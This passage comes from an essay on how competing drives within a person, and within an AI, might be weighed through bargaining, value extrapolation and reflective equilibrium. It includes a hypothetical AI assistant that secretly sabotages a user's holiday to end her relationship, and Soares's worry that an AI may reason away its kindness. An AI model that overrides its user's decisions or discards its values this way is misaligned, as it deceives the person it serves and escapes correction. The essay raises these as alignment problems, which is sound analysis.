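London and Mohseni mention other bargaining rules, including one that gives each side the same gain and another, named after Kalai and Smorodinsky, that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both also give 0.75 here. Drawing gets half of whatever her career can't seize, so if her career could seize nine hours, drawing would get thirty minutes.

In this way, the effects of suppression can outlast the suppression. Nora can give her career half the time without any agreement only because she is able to suppress her wish to draw. Even if she stops suppressing it, considers both wishes calmly and applies a rule that economists consider fair, drawing will still get less time because she could have suppressed it. Her friends couldn't detect this, because she draws every week, openly and by agreement, and has no hidden wish that would return under stress.

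A wish gets more time under the rule if it is harder to suppress. If she would spend two hours drawing even without an agreement, say by filling her files with sketches when she is supposed to be working, the rule would maximise (*x* − 0.5)(0.8 − *x*) and give drawing three and a half hours. Someone who is unusually good at suppressing thoughts would therefore tend to strike worse bargains for her weaker drives than someone who is bad at it.

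Nora could set both disagreement points to zero, ignoring the time her career could take without an agreement. The rule would then split the time evenly. But her career would get exactly the five hours it could have taken anyway, so it would gain nothing by keeping the agreement. Firms and countries have to take each other's alternatives seriously because the other side can walk away. Nora's career can't leave her, but the agreement can still fail if she slips back into suppressing the wish to draw.

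### Drawing in some other year

In *Geometric Rationality*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022) generalises the idea behind Nash's product. He uses the term "geometric rationality" for methods that maximise the average logarithm of a quantity, not the average of the quantity itself. Nash's rule is one of them, since maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero, so the rule avoids leaving anyone with nothing.

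Even so, a drive can get nothing for long stretches if we define it too broadly. In *respecting your local preferences*, Garrabrant imagines a person who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. The person might be in any of five situations and chooses in advance how to spend his time in each. An hour's effort does twice as much good in situation 2 as in situation 1, three times as much in situation 3, and so on.

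If he treats the wish to play as a single drive to maximize total hours across all five situations, Nash's rule has him play constantly in the two where he can do least good and never in the other three. Garrabrant thinks this is a mistake, because someone who wants to play a game tonight gains nothing from the games he would have played if his life had gone differently. So he divides the wish into five, one for each situation, and gives each a fifth of the original weight.

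| Good done per hour | Time for games, one pooled wish | Time for games, five separate wishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% |

With separate wishes, the person does as much good in total as if he played exactly a third of the time in every situation, but he plays more overall. He plays less than a third of the time only where his efforts do the most good.

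Nora could make the pooling mistake by promising to spend the quiet years of her career drawing. Her wish to draw would have a generous share on paper, but if the firm never had a quiet year, she would never draw. Whether the promise is fair depends on what she wants. If she wants to become good at drawing at some point in her life, she might be able to do that after she retires, but waiting until then would do little for the restlessness she feels this Thursday.

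Nash's rule also gives odd results when a choice can't be divided. If Nora had to spend next year either at the firm or at art school, then under the weighted product she should draw lots, with a 60 percent chance of the firm. In standard decision theory, a lottery can't be better than both of its prizes. After the draw, one drive gets nothing for a year, though it did have a chance. A December 2025 restatement of Garrabrant's ideas, *unpacking geometric rationality*, found many open questions.

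### When weight goes to the better forecaster

Drives can also disagree about what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved a theorem about two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. He had countries and couples in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to drives.

The parties want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each party judges policies by its own beliefs. If they share beliefs, every such policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch shows that fixed weights are not enough if their beliefs differ.

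In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. They could tell the robot to cut the cake in half. But if they tell it to give the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when the cake looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, though it will leave one of them with no cake.

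Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy works like a series of such bets. At each step, the machine multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. It then maximises the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, calculating each one from that party's own beliefs.

Suppose Nora's two drives start with equal weights and a client phones after six on ten Thursdays in a row. Her ambition had given each call a probability of 0.8, and her wish to draw had given it 0.6. Over ten calls, these probabilities multiply to about 0.107 for ambition and 0.006 for the wish to draw. The first is nearly 18 times the second, so the wish to draw keeps about 5 percent of the weight.

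| Calls so far | Career's weight | Drawing's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 81% | 19% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |

If each drive's utility equals its share of the time, drawing loses all its hours after the first call, because the sum is largest when the drive with more weight gets all the time. If returns diminish instead, drawing falls from five hours a week to about two minutes after ten calls. Nora has learned only about her clients' habits, not about how much she likes to draw.

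Nora might not see it that way. Critch suggests that if people act roughly like this, a shift of weight towards one set of values may feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question. Nora could sincerely report that she had discovered what really matters to her.

*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023), an essay about what it would mean to align an AI with people whose parts disagree, calls the result "somewhat cruel" because a part could lose its values just for being worse at modelling the world. The idea is mainly Kulveit's. He adds that if parts have limited capacity to think, those whose values are easy to work out can spend more of it on prediction, and will gain at the expense of the others. Nora can judge how well she is meeting her ambition by checking her billable hours and rank, but she needs a good deal of thought to tell whether a drawing is any good.

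The bet is reasonably defensible when Alice and Bob sign a contract because each expects to gain from it, but Nora's wish to draw never agreed to one. The theorem also applies only to parties who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Drives in one head use the same eyes and memory, and Kulveit's model gives all the parts a single picture of the world. If Nora's drives came to hold the same beliefs before bargaining, perhaps through the sort of dialogue that therapists use, the weights wouldn't change.

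Pareto optimality doesn't protect a weak drive. Critch points out that a policy that serves one party and completely ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, since any change would make the favoured party worse off. He leaves out disagreement points and lists them among the problems still to solve.

### Vetoes and contracts

A veto seems to protect the weaker drives better. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, suggested in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that people often behave like a committee that changes something only if no member objects. He showed that such a committee can represent any preferences that aren't circular. When a reader objected that this made it too easy to find subagents, he answered that avoiding circular preferences is a demanding condition. He offers only conjectures about whether brains contain such committees.

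A veto protects what a drive already has. If Nora goes to the Thursday class, her wish to draw can veto quitting, but if she doesn't go, her ambition can veto starting. The same two drives could keep her in either life for decades, depending on where she began. Similarly, *Selection processes for subagents* notes that traders in a market can end up with very different outcomes depending on each one's starting wealth, even though in each case no further trade would suit everyone.

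Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth withdrew his claim that there is nothing wrong with such a committee. His example is about pizza toppings, but it works for jobs as well. Suppose offers reach Nora at random, and her drives rate three posts like this, with higher numbers better:

| Post | Career | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Her present post | 2 | 1 |
| A senior post with Thursdays free | 3 | 2 |
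| A part-time post | 1 | 3 |

Both drives favor the senior post over her present one. But if someone offers her the part-time post first, her ambition vetoes it. If she already has the part-time post, her wish to draw vetoes a move to the senior one. So she may stay in her present post because no one offers her the senior one directly.

The two drives could do better with a contract. Her ambition agrees to let her move, with some probability, from her present post to the part-time one. In exchange, her wish to draw agrees to let her move, with some other probability, from the part-time post to the senior one. They set the probabilities so that she spends as much time in the part-time post as before, on average. She then spends less time in her present post and more in the senior one, which suits both drives.

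Wentworth concludes that drives have a reason to keep making such contracts until the person has one consistent ranking of her options. From outside, she would then look like someone with a single set of values. He calls this argument intuitive, not rigorous. It assumes that the drives expect the same offers, since otherwise they might prefer to bet, as Alice and Bob did. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they judge each offer.

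Signing the contract benefits the wish to draw on average, but that drive gives up its veto and may lose out, depending on the random numbers. Many contracts would also be better for both drives than no contract, so the drives would have to bargain over which one to sign. The drive with the stronger disagreement point could again get most of the benefit.

### Keeping a bargain with oneself

Nobody outside Nora can enforce a contract between her drives. In his 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains how people may enforce such agreements on themselves. He thinks the main parties to these agreements are a person's successive selves, such as Nora on Monday and Nora on Thursday.

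They disagree because people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. A simple formula for this divides the size of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Suppose finishing a memo on Thursday evening brings relief worth 5 straight away, while going to the class brings satisfaction worth 9 the next day, when Nora looks at what she drew. On Monday, the memo is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the class 9/5 = 1.8, so she plans to go to the class. By Thursday evening, the memo is worth 5 and the class only 9/2 = 4.5, so she stays at her desk.

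Ainslie's solution is for Nora to treat each choice as a precedent. If she believes that skipping class tonight means she will also skip it the next two weeks, she has to compare three memos with three classes. Together, the memos are worth about 5.96 to her now and the classes about 6.06, so she goes. Each week she cooperates because she expects her later selves to follow her example, much as two traders may deal honestly with each other to keep future business.

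This works poorly for a drive with few occasions to act. If the class met once a year, the later classes would be so heavily discounted that even a lifetime of them wouldn't outweigh tonight's memo. Her career comes up every day, so it gets far more support from precedent. Its rule is also easy to check, since Nora knows whether she stayed until eight, while "draw when it matters" is much easier to fudge.

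Ainslie warned that personal rules can make people rigid, because they come to care more about the precedent a choice sets than about the situation they are in. Nora might make herself go to the class with a fever because she fears that skipping it would set a bad precedent.

### A learner for each need

Computer simulations offer one reason to keep weaker drives separate instead of merging them into a single goal. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues simulated agents that moved around a grid containing four resources. Each agent had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, which fell steadily unless it found the matching resource. Its task was to keep all four levels at 5.

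One type of agent had a single learner, rewarded for how well the agent met all four needs combined. The other had four learners, each rewarded for meeting only one need. At every step, each of the four estimated how good each possible move would be for its need, and the agent made the move with the highest total estimate.

Agents with separate learners needed hardly any random exploration to find good behaviour, while those with a single learner needed a carefully chosen amount. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that while the agent is meeting one need, the other learners can learn from places they wouldn't have led it to. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agents had never experienced. The single-learner agents then did badly on the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, but the agents with separate learners did almost as well as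 before.

Their later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in a wider range of simulated environments. Agents with separate learners also coped well as the number of needs grew. If people are at all like this, keeping her wish to draw could help Nora when her circumstances change. If she lost her job, for instance, she would already know something about another way to spend her time.

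These agents add up the learners' estimates. Adding left drawing with no hours in the first example, but it does less harm here because a neglected need becomes more pressing. In the 2022 simulations, the strength of each learner's drive was the square of the shortfall. When a level was 4 below its target, gaining one unit reduced the drive from 16 to 9, but when it was 1 below, gaining one unit reduced it only from 1 to 0. So the more the agent neglected a need, the more reason it had to turn to it.

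Hunger works roughly like that, but the wish to draw may not. Nietzsche thought a drive could wither when a person avoids every occasion for it. If Nora's wish to draw withers that way, neglect reduces its claim on her time, and adding up would give it less and less. The 2022 simulations can't show how a weak drive would do, because all four needs had the same target and started at the same level.

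### Finding more to divide

Nora has been dividing hours as though they were all alike. London and Mohseni argue that people in a conflict should first look more closely at what each side values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Any slice one of them gets seems to be lost to the other, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

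Suppose Nora works out that her career mostly needs weekday evenings, when clients phone, and that she mostly wants to draw in daylight at weekends. Her career gets 0.8 of its value from weekday evenings and 0.2 from weekends, while drawing gets 0.3 and 0.7. If she splits both periods evenly, each drive gets 0.5. If she gives weekday evenings to her career and weekends to drawing, her career gets 0.8 and drawing gets 0.7.

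London and Mohseni call this value refinement, and they prove that a person who loses nothing by doing it should expect to gain. An option like "make time for drawing" is a bundle of more specific options. If she chooses the bundle, she gets something like their average value, but if she considers them separately, she can choose the best one.

They then turn to zero-sum conflicts, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. One side discovers that one of its actions comes in two versions. The versions change each side's payoffs by small random amounts that average zero, and what a version does for one side is independent of what it does for the other. London and Mohseni conclude that both sides should expect to gain, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to change alone.)

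The argument works for the side that does the refining, which can pick the version that suits it better, but is much weaker for the other side. By London and Mohseni's own calculation, the other side's average gain is zero to a first approximation, because nobody chose the version with its interests in mind. They argue that it must still share in the benefits of the best equilibrium, but a small change of this kind normally leaves only one equilibrium, so there is no better one to select. Refinement can turn a zero-sum conflict into one where both sides gain, but only the side that refines can count on gaining. If Nora reflects only with her ambition in mind, she will probably find better ways to serve it.

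Their theorem about Nash bargaining has a similar gap. According to the theorem, when two sides discover that a resource has two parts, which they value differently, both should expect a better bargain. The proof assumes that neither side can do worse than under the old split, because that split is still available. But its availability guarantees only that the *product* of the gains won't fall.

Bargaining over weekdays and weekends separately can leave one drive worse off. In this example, Nora's career values every hour equally. Drawing gets half its value from the first tenth of the weekday hours, which is enough for one class, and the other half from weekend hours, in proportion to how many it has. Weekdays and weekends contain equal amounts of free time, and both disagreement points are zero. If Nora treats all her free time as one lump, Nash's rule gives drawing a tenth of it, so her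 career's utility is 0.90 and drawing's is 0.55. If she separates weekdays from weekends, the rule gives drawing a tenth of the weekday hours and 45 percent of the weekend hours, and both drives get 0.725. The product of the utilities rises from 0.495 to 0.526, but her career is worse off. If the two drives swapped preferences, drawing would be worse off instead.

The results also depend on what London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle. Under this principle, a rational person's present valuation of an option should equal the average of the valuations she expects to reach by thinking about it more. She can therefore expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction.

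Holyoak and Simon's students broke this principle without knowing it, since anyone who knew which verdict a student was leaning towards could have predicted how the student's opinions would change. If Nora can predict before her week off that drawing will seem childish to her by the end, she can't rely on these theorems to show that the week will do her drives any good.

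## Extrapolating a person's values

An AI that acted on Nora's extrapolated volition would try to predict where twenty years of thinking about drawing would lead her, which she can't find out for herself by next Thursday. If a week of thinking can suppress or devalue a weak drive, decades of simulated thinking might do so more thoroughly, and the real Nora wouldn't notice because she wouldn't be the one doing the thinking.

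### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known proposal for such an AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Correcting one fact is enough to find Fred's volition about the boxes. For harder questions, an AI would have to predict what Fred would want if he improved in four ways:

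- He knows more.
- He thinks faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking more cleverly.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. If he hates someone and wishes he didn't, the AI considers what he would want with less hatred.
- He has "grown up farther together" with everyone else, so the AI also predicts how people would influence one another.

The AI would do this for all of humankind and act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Hence "coherent".

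The conditions could help or harm a weak drive. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version of them, in which people know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or are better able to modify themselves. Perfect self-knowledge would reveal Nora's wish to draw even if she had kept it out of mind for years, but better self-control might just help her suppress it.

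Yudkowsky didn't mean to discard people's lesser drives. He argues against giving an AI ten moral principles because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that served ten of them would disregard the rest. If extrapolation removed the lesser drives before the AI acted, it would recreate that problem.

### Spread, muddle and the power to block

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is high when nobody can predict what the person would end up wanting. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain if he didn't get a banana but wouldn't want it if he did. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

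When spread is high, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. Suppose it simulates Nora's reflection a hundred times, and 55 of the simulated Noras still want to draw. The AI should then not close off drawing. But if 97 of them find drawing childish, the spread is low and the AI can be confident, even though coherence shifts alone might have produced that agreement. So measuring spread protects a value that reflection sometimes removes, but it doesn't flag one that reflection nearly always removes.

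Muddle could weaken Nora's wish further. In this scheme, a preference counts for more if strong feelings or a settled philosophy support it, and opposition counts for less if it is muddled. Nora has spent years working out why her career matters but has hardly thought about why drawing does, and when she imagines herself at the studio she worries about work.

The most promising protection is a rule that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, especially when what is being prevented is narrow and specific. Yudkowsky imagines a case where our distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now.

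Among many people, this could protect a minority fairly well. Coherence also isn't decided by majority vote, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

Applied within one person, the rule might let Nora's wish to draw block a permanent loss, such as a contract that forbade her ever to draw again, but it wouldn't get her a free Thursday. And the proposal as written gives the power to block to extrapolated people, not to their drives. The AI works out a single volition for Nora before comparing it with anyone else's, so if her wish to draw drops out at that stage, it can't block anything later.

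Even among people, the protection is less secure than it looks. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demotes the rules about coherence and influence to features of a world that humankind might choose to live in. He would include them in the AI's first procedure only if they didn't make that procedure hard to change, because a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise.

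He concedes that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He won't write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone. He allows for a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off. But a judge who looked at Nora's future might see only a contented lawyer.

### The vote, the parts or the whole system

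*The self-unalignment problem* treats a person's choices as the result of something like an inner vote, a procedure that turns what her parts want into action. An AI could align itself with those choices, with the parts, or with the whole system, but any of these options could override something she cares about.

If an AI assistant aligns with the output of a person's inner vote, it does what she asks, and any part of her that lost the vote stays outvoted and may end up worse off. In the essay's example, someone asks an AI assistant to help her be more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art compete with work for her attention, so making her care less about them would probably help, at least for a while. A clever assistant might realise that she doesn't really want this and still do it, because she asked to be more productive. An assistant that learns how her inner vote works could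 also increase her approval by changing the vote.

An AI that aligns with the parts of a person could work against what she asks for. This approach might seem kinder, because the AI would learn what each part wants and work out a better settlement than she could manage herself. For example, a woman might ask an assistant to help choose a holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, that she could get over this fear by staying at a friend's place, and that she would secretly prefer someone less selfish. It therefore books a horrible hotel to provoke a fight that leads to a break-up.

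The assistant may be right about every one of her parts, but it still overruled her decision to stay with him and go on holiday. It also gave her no chance to say it had misjudged her.

Yudkowsky proposes a rule that would forbid this, but only for people helping other people. Under this rule, a friend shouldn't extrapolate your wishes beyond the point where you would readily agree if he explained his reasoning, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too inclined to run one another's lives. Yudkowsky expects an AI to need different precautions. It might extrapolate much further, to conclusions that a person would accept only after long education and argument.

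Suppose the AI instead learns a model of the whole person, including her inner vote and her beliefs, and then gives the model more computing power for reflection. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that nobody knows whether the model's parts would grow in proportion. Values such as Nora's wish to draw well could lose influence just because they are harder to represent, much as a drive loses influence under Critch's theorem when it forecasts badly.

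Asking people which of their own preferences they prefer doesn't settle the matter, because those higher-level preferences conflict too. There may be many stable combinations of preferences and higher-level preferences. The essay describes coherent extrapolated volition as on the right track but far from anything an engineer could build. I would state the difficulty more narrowly. Any of several ordinary-looking design choices could delete a minority value without anyone intending it.

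### Which judgments get in

Extrapolating a person's values can preserve only the values that are included in the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method that starts with the judgments a person holds and looks for principles that match them. John Rawls, who named the method, first set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

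Rejecting judgments made in passing moods is sensible for questions of justice, where a frightened or greedy judge is likely to be wrong. But it would tend to exclude Nora's wish to draw, which she feels mostly when she is restless at her desk, and never with much confidence. People feel their minority values only occasionally, so a filter that rejects passing moods may reject most of the evidence for them.

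An AI that could read Nora's brain would at least find the wish. But Yudkowsky also says that Fred's volition should include only the desires Fred would want it to include. The AI asks Fred which desires to include before it asks what he wants done. If it asked Nora in a week when drawing seemed childish, she might sincerely tell it to leave drawing out.

### How strongly the process prefers simplicity

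Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the search for reflective equilibrium into a model that a computer can run. A simulated person starts with some commitments, which are the sentences she accepts. She picks the theory that best fits them, adjusts her commitments to the theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Three measures guide her:

- *Account* is how closely the theory's implications match her current commitments.
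- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how many of her initial commitments she has kept.

Each measure has a maximum of 1, and she tries to maximise a weighted sum of the three. In the main examples, the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

One of these examples has the same structure as Nora's problem. It has seven sentences, and the person starts with a view on five of them. A single principle implies four of those views and has no bearing on the fifth. For Nora, the principle might be that professional success comes first, which implies that she should stay late for clients, take the big case, keep up with tax law and turn down part-time work. Her fifth view is that drawing matters.

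She has three options for the fifth commitment, and each lowers one of the measures. The model squares deviations, so being off by one sentence in seven adds a penalty of (1/7)², or about 0.02, before weighting.

| What she does with "drawing matters" | Measure that falls | Weight | Loss in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it | Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Keeps it without a principle behind it | Account | 0.35 | 0.007 |
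| Makes it a second principle | Systematicity | 0.55 | 0.011 |

She drops drawing because that loses the least. It contradicted nothing else she believed, and she learned nothing new about it. If systematicity had the lowest weight of the three, she would retain drawing as a second principle.

In Beisbart and colleagues' four examples, the person ends up with three of her three initial commitments, three of four, three of five, and four of five. They observe that she typically drops commitments that have few connections to the others. In the three-of-five case, two outcomes are equally good and chance decides between them. In the run they describe, she first adopts a separate principle for one outlying commitment, then drops the principle to simplify her theory, and then drops the commitment.

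Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, proves that if faithfulness has no weight, every best outcome consists of one principle and its consequences. He notes that a flaw in the model exaggerates this tendency, because a theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity however little it implies. The model also treats all commitments as equally strong. Weighting them by strength would help a cherished commitment that fits poorly with the rest, but it would do less for a value that has little weight to begin with.

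Philosophers have usually worried that reflective equilibrium changes too little, so that a person who starts with prejudices ends up with a more coherent version of them. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this on 11,250 simulated starting positions. He compared the model with deliberately conservative procedures, such as keeping all initial commitments unless they conflict, and then dropping one at random. With some weights, the model was clearly less conservative than these procedures. Those weights generally favoured account and systematicity, the same measures that led to Nora losing her drawing.

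The simulations can't tell us how often real people would lose a value in this way. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compares four versions of the model and concludes that the results depend too much on the setup for any general verdict. It checks whether the outcomes are consistent and optimal, which leaves open how many outlying commitments survive. But the worked examples do establish that a process can delete a harmless value while following its own rules perfectly. (AI researchers discuss a similar pull towards simple principles in AI systems as value systematization.)

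### The order of reflection

The simulated person in that model sees every relevant sentence at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who meet cases one at a time, as real people do. When a principle clashes with an intuition about a case, a person can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the principle, or become more tolerant of exceptions to it. All four are legitimate, and two people who begin with the same views can choose differently and end up in different equilibria. In the simulations, people left to themselves tended to diverge, and they could diverge even when they shared intuitions, starting principles and ways of handling conflicts.

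So Nora might ignore her first pang about a missed class, or she might treat it as an exception to her principle. Even if she reflected flawlessly from then on in either case, she might still draw in only one of them.

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, explains in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* why mistakes made during reflection may not cancel out. Reflection stops when a person's morality is consistent by its own standards, and those standards needn't include the values she started with. Suppose she tries to balance the preservation of cultures against individual freedom. If she abandons either at any point, the problem becomes much easier, and the abandoned value is unlikely to return.

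Even a small chance of recovering lost values can make a large difference. If each round of reflection has a 1 percent chance of mistakenly removing drawing from Nora's values, and lost values never return, drawing has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred rounds (0.99^100). If a lost value instead has a 5 percent chance of returning in each round, Nora would value drawing about 83 percent of the time in the long run.

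Armstrong's suggested remedies include reducing errors, staying close to the starting point, and working out what bad endpoints have in common to avoid them. One of his ideas is to require the final values to be about as complex as human values. That would count against Nora ending up with a single principle, but her values could be that complex without including drawing.

In a 2019 research agenda, he proposed starting from "partial preferences", the limited mental comparisons people make, such as that an evening at the studio would be better than one at the desk. The AI would collect these, contradictions included, and combine them using weights, so a preference wouldn't have to fit a theory to count. This deals well with the problem in the last table. But it doesn't guarantee that Nora would get to draw, since a value can have 40 percent of the weight in the sum and still get none of her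 time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that good reflection leads to a single set of values. His essay *An even deeper atheism* discusses the common worry that an AI with a mind made of messy, interconnected parts will resolve its tensions in ways that depend on small details. He points out that human minds fit this description too. If no moral facts correct mistaken values the way evidence corrects mistaken beliefs, little besides consistency and the starting point constrains the result. He calls the idea that humans would converge through reflection a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. It may still be true, and slightly different versions of one person might converge even if different people don't.

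The differences could matter a lot if a powerful AI then pursued the result as hard as it could. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's example of a future that keeps every human value except the dislike of boredom, and in which people replay one perfect experience forever. Few of us would list avoiding boredom among our deepest values. Carlsmith adds that some of his friends would be content with such a future.

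An AI could guard against results that depend on the order of the cases by running the reflection many times, shuffling the cases and slightly changing the weights each time. If drawing survived in only some runs, the spread would be high and the AI should leave the decision to Nora. This wouldn't help if every run shared the same bias.

### Who picks the true self

Yudkowsky asks the AI to extrapolate the person Fred wishes he were. Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. He also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that this hope will grow. When it simulates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan. The AI concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

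Almost everyone will agree with the verdict, but the last step in the argument proves very little, because a person will see no point in acting on any motive that has been weakened enough. If the AI simulated a Nora with less love of drawing, she wouldn't want to draw, and a simulated Fred with weaker moral beliefs might be quite happy to kill Steve.

The result therefore depends mostly on Fred's hope of becoming someone without hatred. Letting such hopes determine the result is also risky. The woman in Friedman's example, who was raised to obey her husband, wants to be rid of her desires to disobey. An AI that extrapolated the person she wishes she were would remove her reluctance to wash the dishes, and might count this as moral growth.

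Someone who answers that her wish to obey isn't really hers may be judging by their own values, because people tend to see the true self in values they share. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe report three studies of how observers identify a person's true self. Observers were more likely to see it in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Their own moral values also affected the judgment, so people with different values could disagree about whether the same change in someone's life reflected that person's true self. The pattern held whether the behaviour came from a feeling or a belief.

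Nora's colleagues would probably say the real Nora is the lawyer, and her friend the illustrator would choose the other Nora. The people who build an extrapolating AI are observers too. Yudkowsky tries to keep the builders' values out by having the AI consult Fred's own judgment of what would make him better. But he acknowledges that the programmers choose the starting procedure, and that different procedures might lead to different endpoints.

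### Values that deserve to go

It would be good for extrapolation to remove some of a person's values. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would be horrified, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and a rule that preserved every value would give them one.

A simpler morality can also be a better one. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that reflection should never make a morality less complex. Another reader objected, giving the example of someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races. Applying the same rules to everybody would make that person's morality simpler, more consistent and much better.

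These are good reasons not to preserve everything, but they don't support deleting values for fitting poorly with the rest, because fit is an unreliable guide to merit. The formal model would treat an isolated cruel impulse and an isolated love of drawing the same way, and a prejudice that fits with a person's other views would survive. Nora might lose her drawing and keep a settled contempt for people who leave the law, since the contempt follows easily from the principle that professional success comes first.

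Asking why the process dropped each value would be more useful. Fred's wish to kill Steve should be dropped because of what it would do to Steve, even if the wish fits well with the rest of Fred's mind. Nora's belief about her grandfather should be dropped because his letters show that it is false. If an AI's only reason for dropping her wish to draw was that her values were tidier without it, she would have good reason to ask for it back.

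## How an AI might settle conflicts among its own values

Nora can decide that drawing doesn't matter, but she can't delete her wish to draw. An AI might be able to remove a value completely by editing its own instructions or the numerical weights that training gave it. The tests for suppression would then detect nothing, whether or not the AI had a good reason for removing the value, just as they would detect nothing after a treatment that erased Nora's wish.

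Researchers disagree about what an AI would do if it could revise its own values. Some expect a compromise in which even weak values keep some influence. Others expect reflection to remove weak values or merge most values into one. So far, experimenters have mostly let language models revise smaller things, such as the written instructions the models follow.

A language model can have conflicting drives even if it feels nothing. If it tends both to tell the truth and to please the person it is talking to, those drives conflict when the truth is unwelcome.

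### A share for every shard

Shard theory tries to explain how a mind trained by reward ends up with several values at once. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) gives the example of a baby who moves about at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue. The taste acts as a reward and strengthens the brain processes that were just active, so he becomes more likely to reach for a red disc like the lollipop when he sees one. A shard is an influence on decisions that reward has strengthened in this way and that certain situations activate. Shards link up as the child grows, and some become complex enough to plan.

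Shards that can plan can also work against each other. In an example close to Nora's life, someone has an offer from a top law school but dislikes her own egotism and thinks the school would make it worse. In shard terms, going there would repeatedly reward her egotistical shard, so her other shards together lead her to decline the offer while they are still strong enough to do so. Nora's years at the firm have rewarded her ambition nearly every day and her drawing hardly at all, so under this theory we would expect the gap between them to keep growing.

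Udell models moral reflection as a negotiation in which the shards look for one policy that gives each capable shard what it seeks in the situations where it is active. Each shard is indifferent to what the policy does in other situations. This could help a drive that is rarely active. For example, a shard that is active only on Thursday evenings is easy to satisfy because it makes no demands during the rest of the week.

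He is hopeful about AI. If training gives an AI a few shards for human values among many strange ones, he argues, those few can bargain on our behalf once the AI is smart enough. They might get only a small share of its attention, but even a small share of what a very powerful AI controls would be a great deal.

The same essay gives a reason for doubt, because Udell expects shards that can plan to "completely route around" simpler ones with conflicting ends. A reflex to comfort a crying person might get nothing, even if a shard that could plan for people's welfare got something. Even a shard that takes part in the bargain may get little, because rules like Nash's give little to a party with little to fall back on. Udell also suggests that shards may weaken their rivals by keeping a mind from thinking certain thoughts, so that those thoughts can't be rewarded. This would be close to Nietzsche's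 method of avoidance and would involve no negotiation.

Udell says shard theory will probably not work out, partly because it has no tidy explanation of why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age. The idea that every shard gets a share in the outcome is therefore worth testing, but it would be rash to build an AI that is safe only if the theory is true.

### Why the stronger value may lose

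Nate Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, expects reflection to go much worse. If training rewards an AI for being kind and some kindness takes hold, that kindness may operate only when the AI is thinking about particular people. When it thinks abstractly about strategy, it may recommend things that aren't kind. Once the AI notices the inconsistency, it has to resolve it, and it may decide that the abstract reasoning was right. If so, it replaces its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose.

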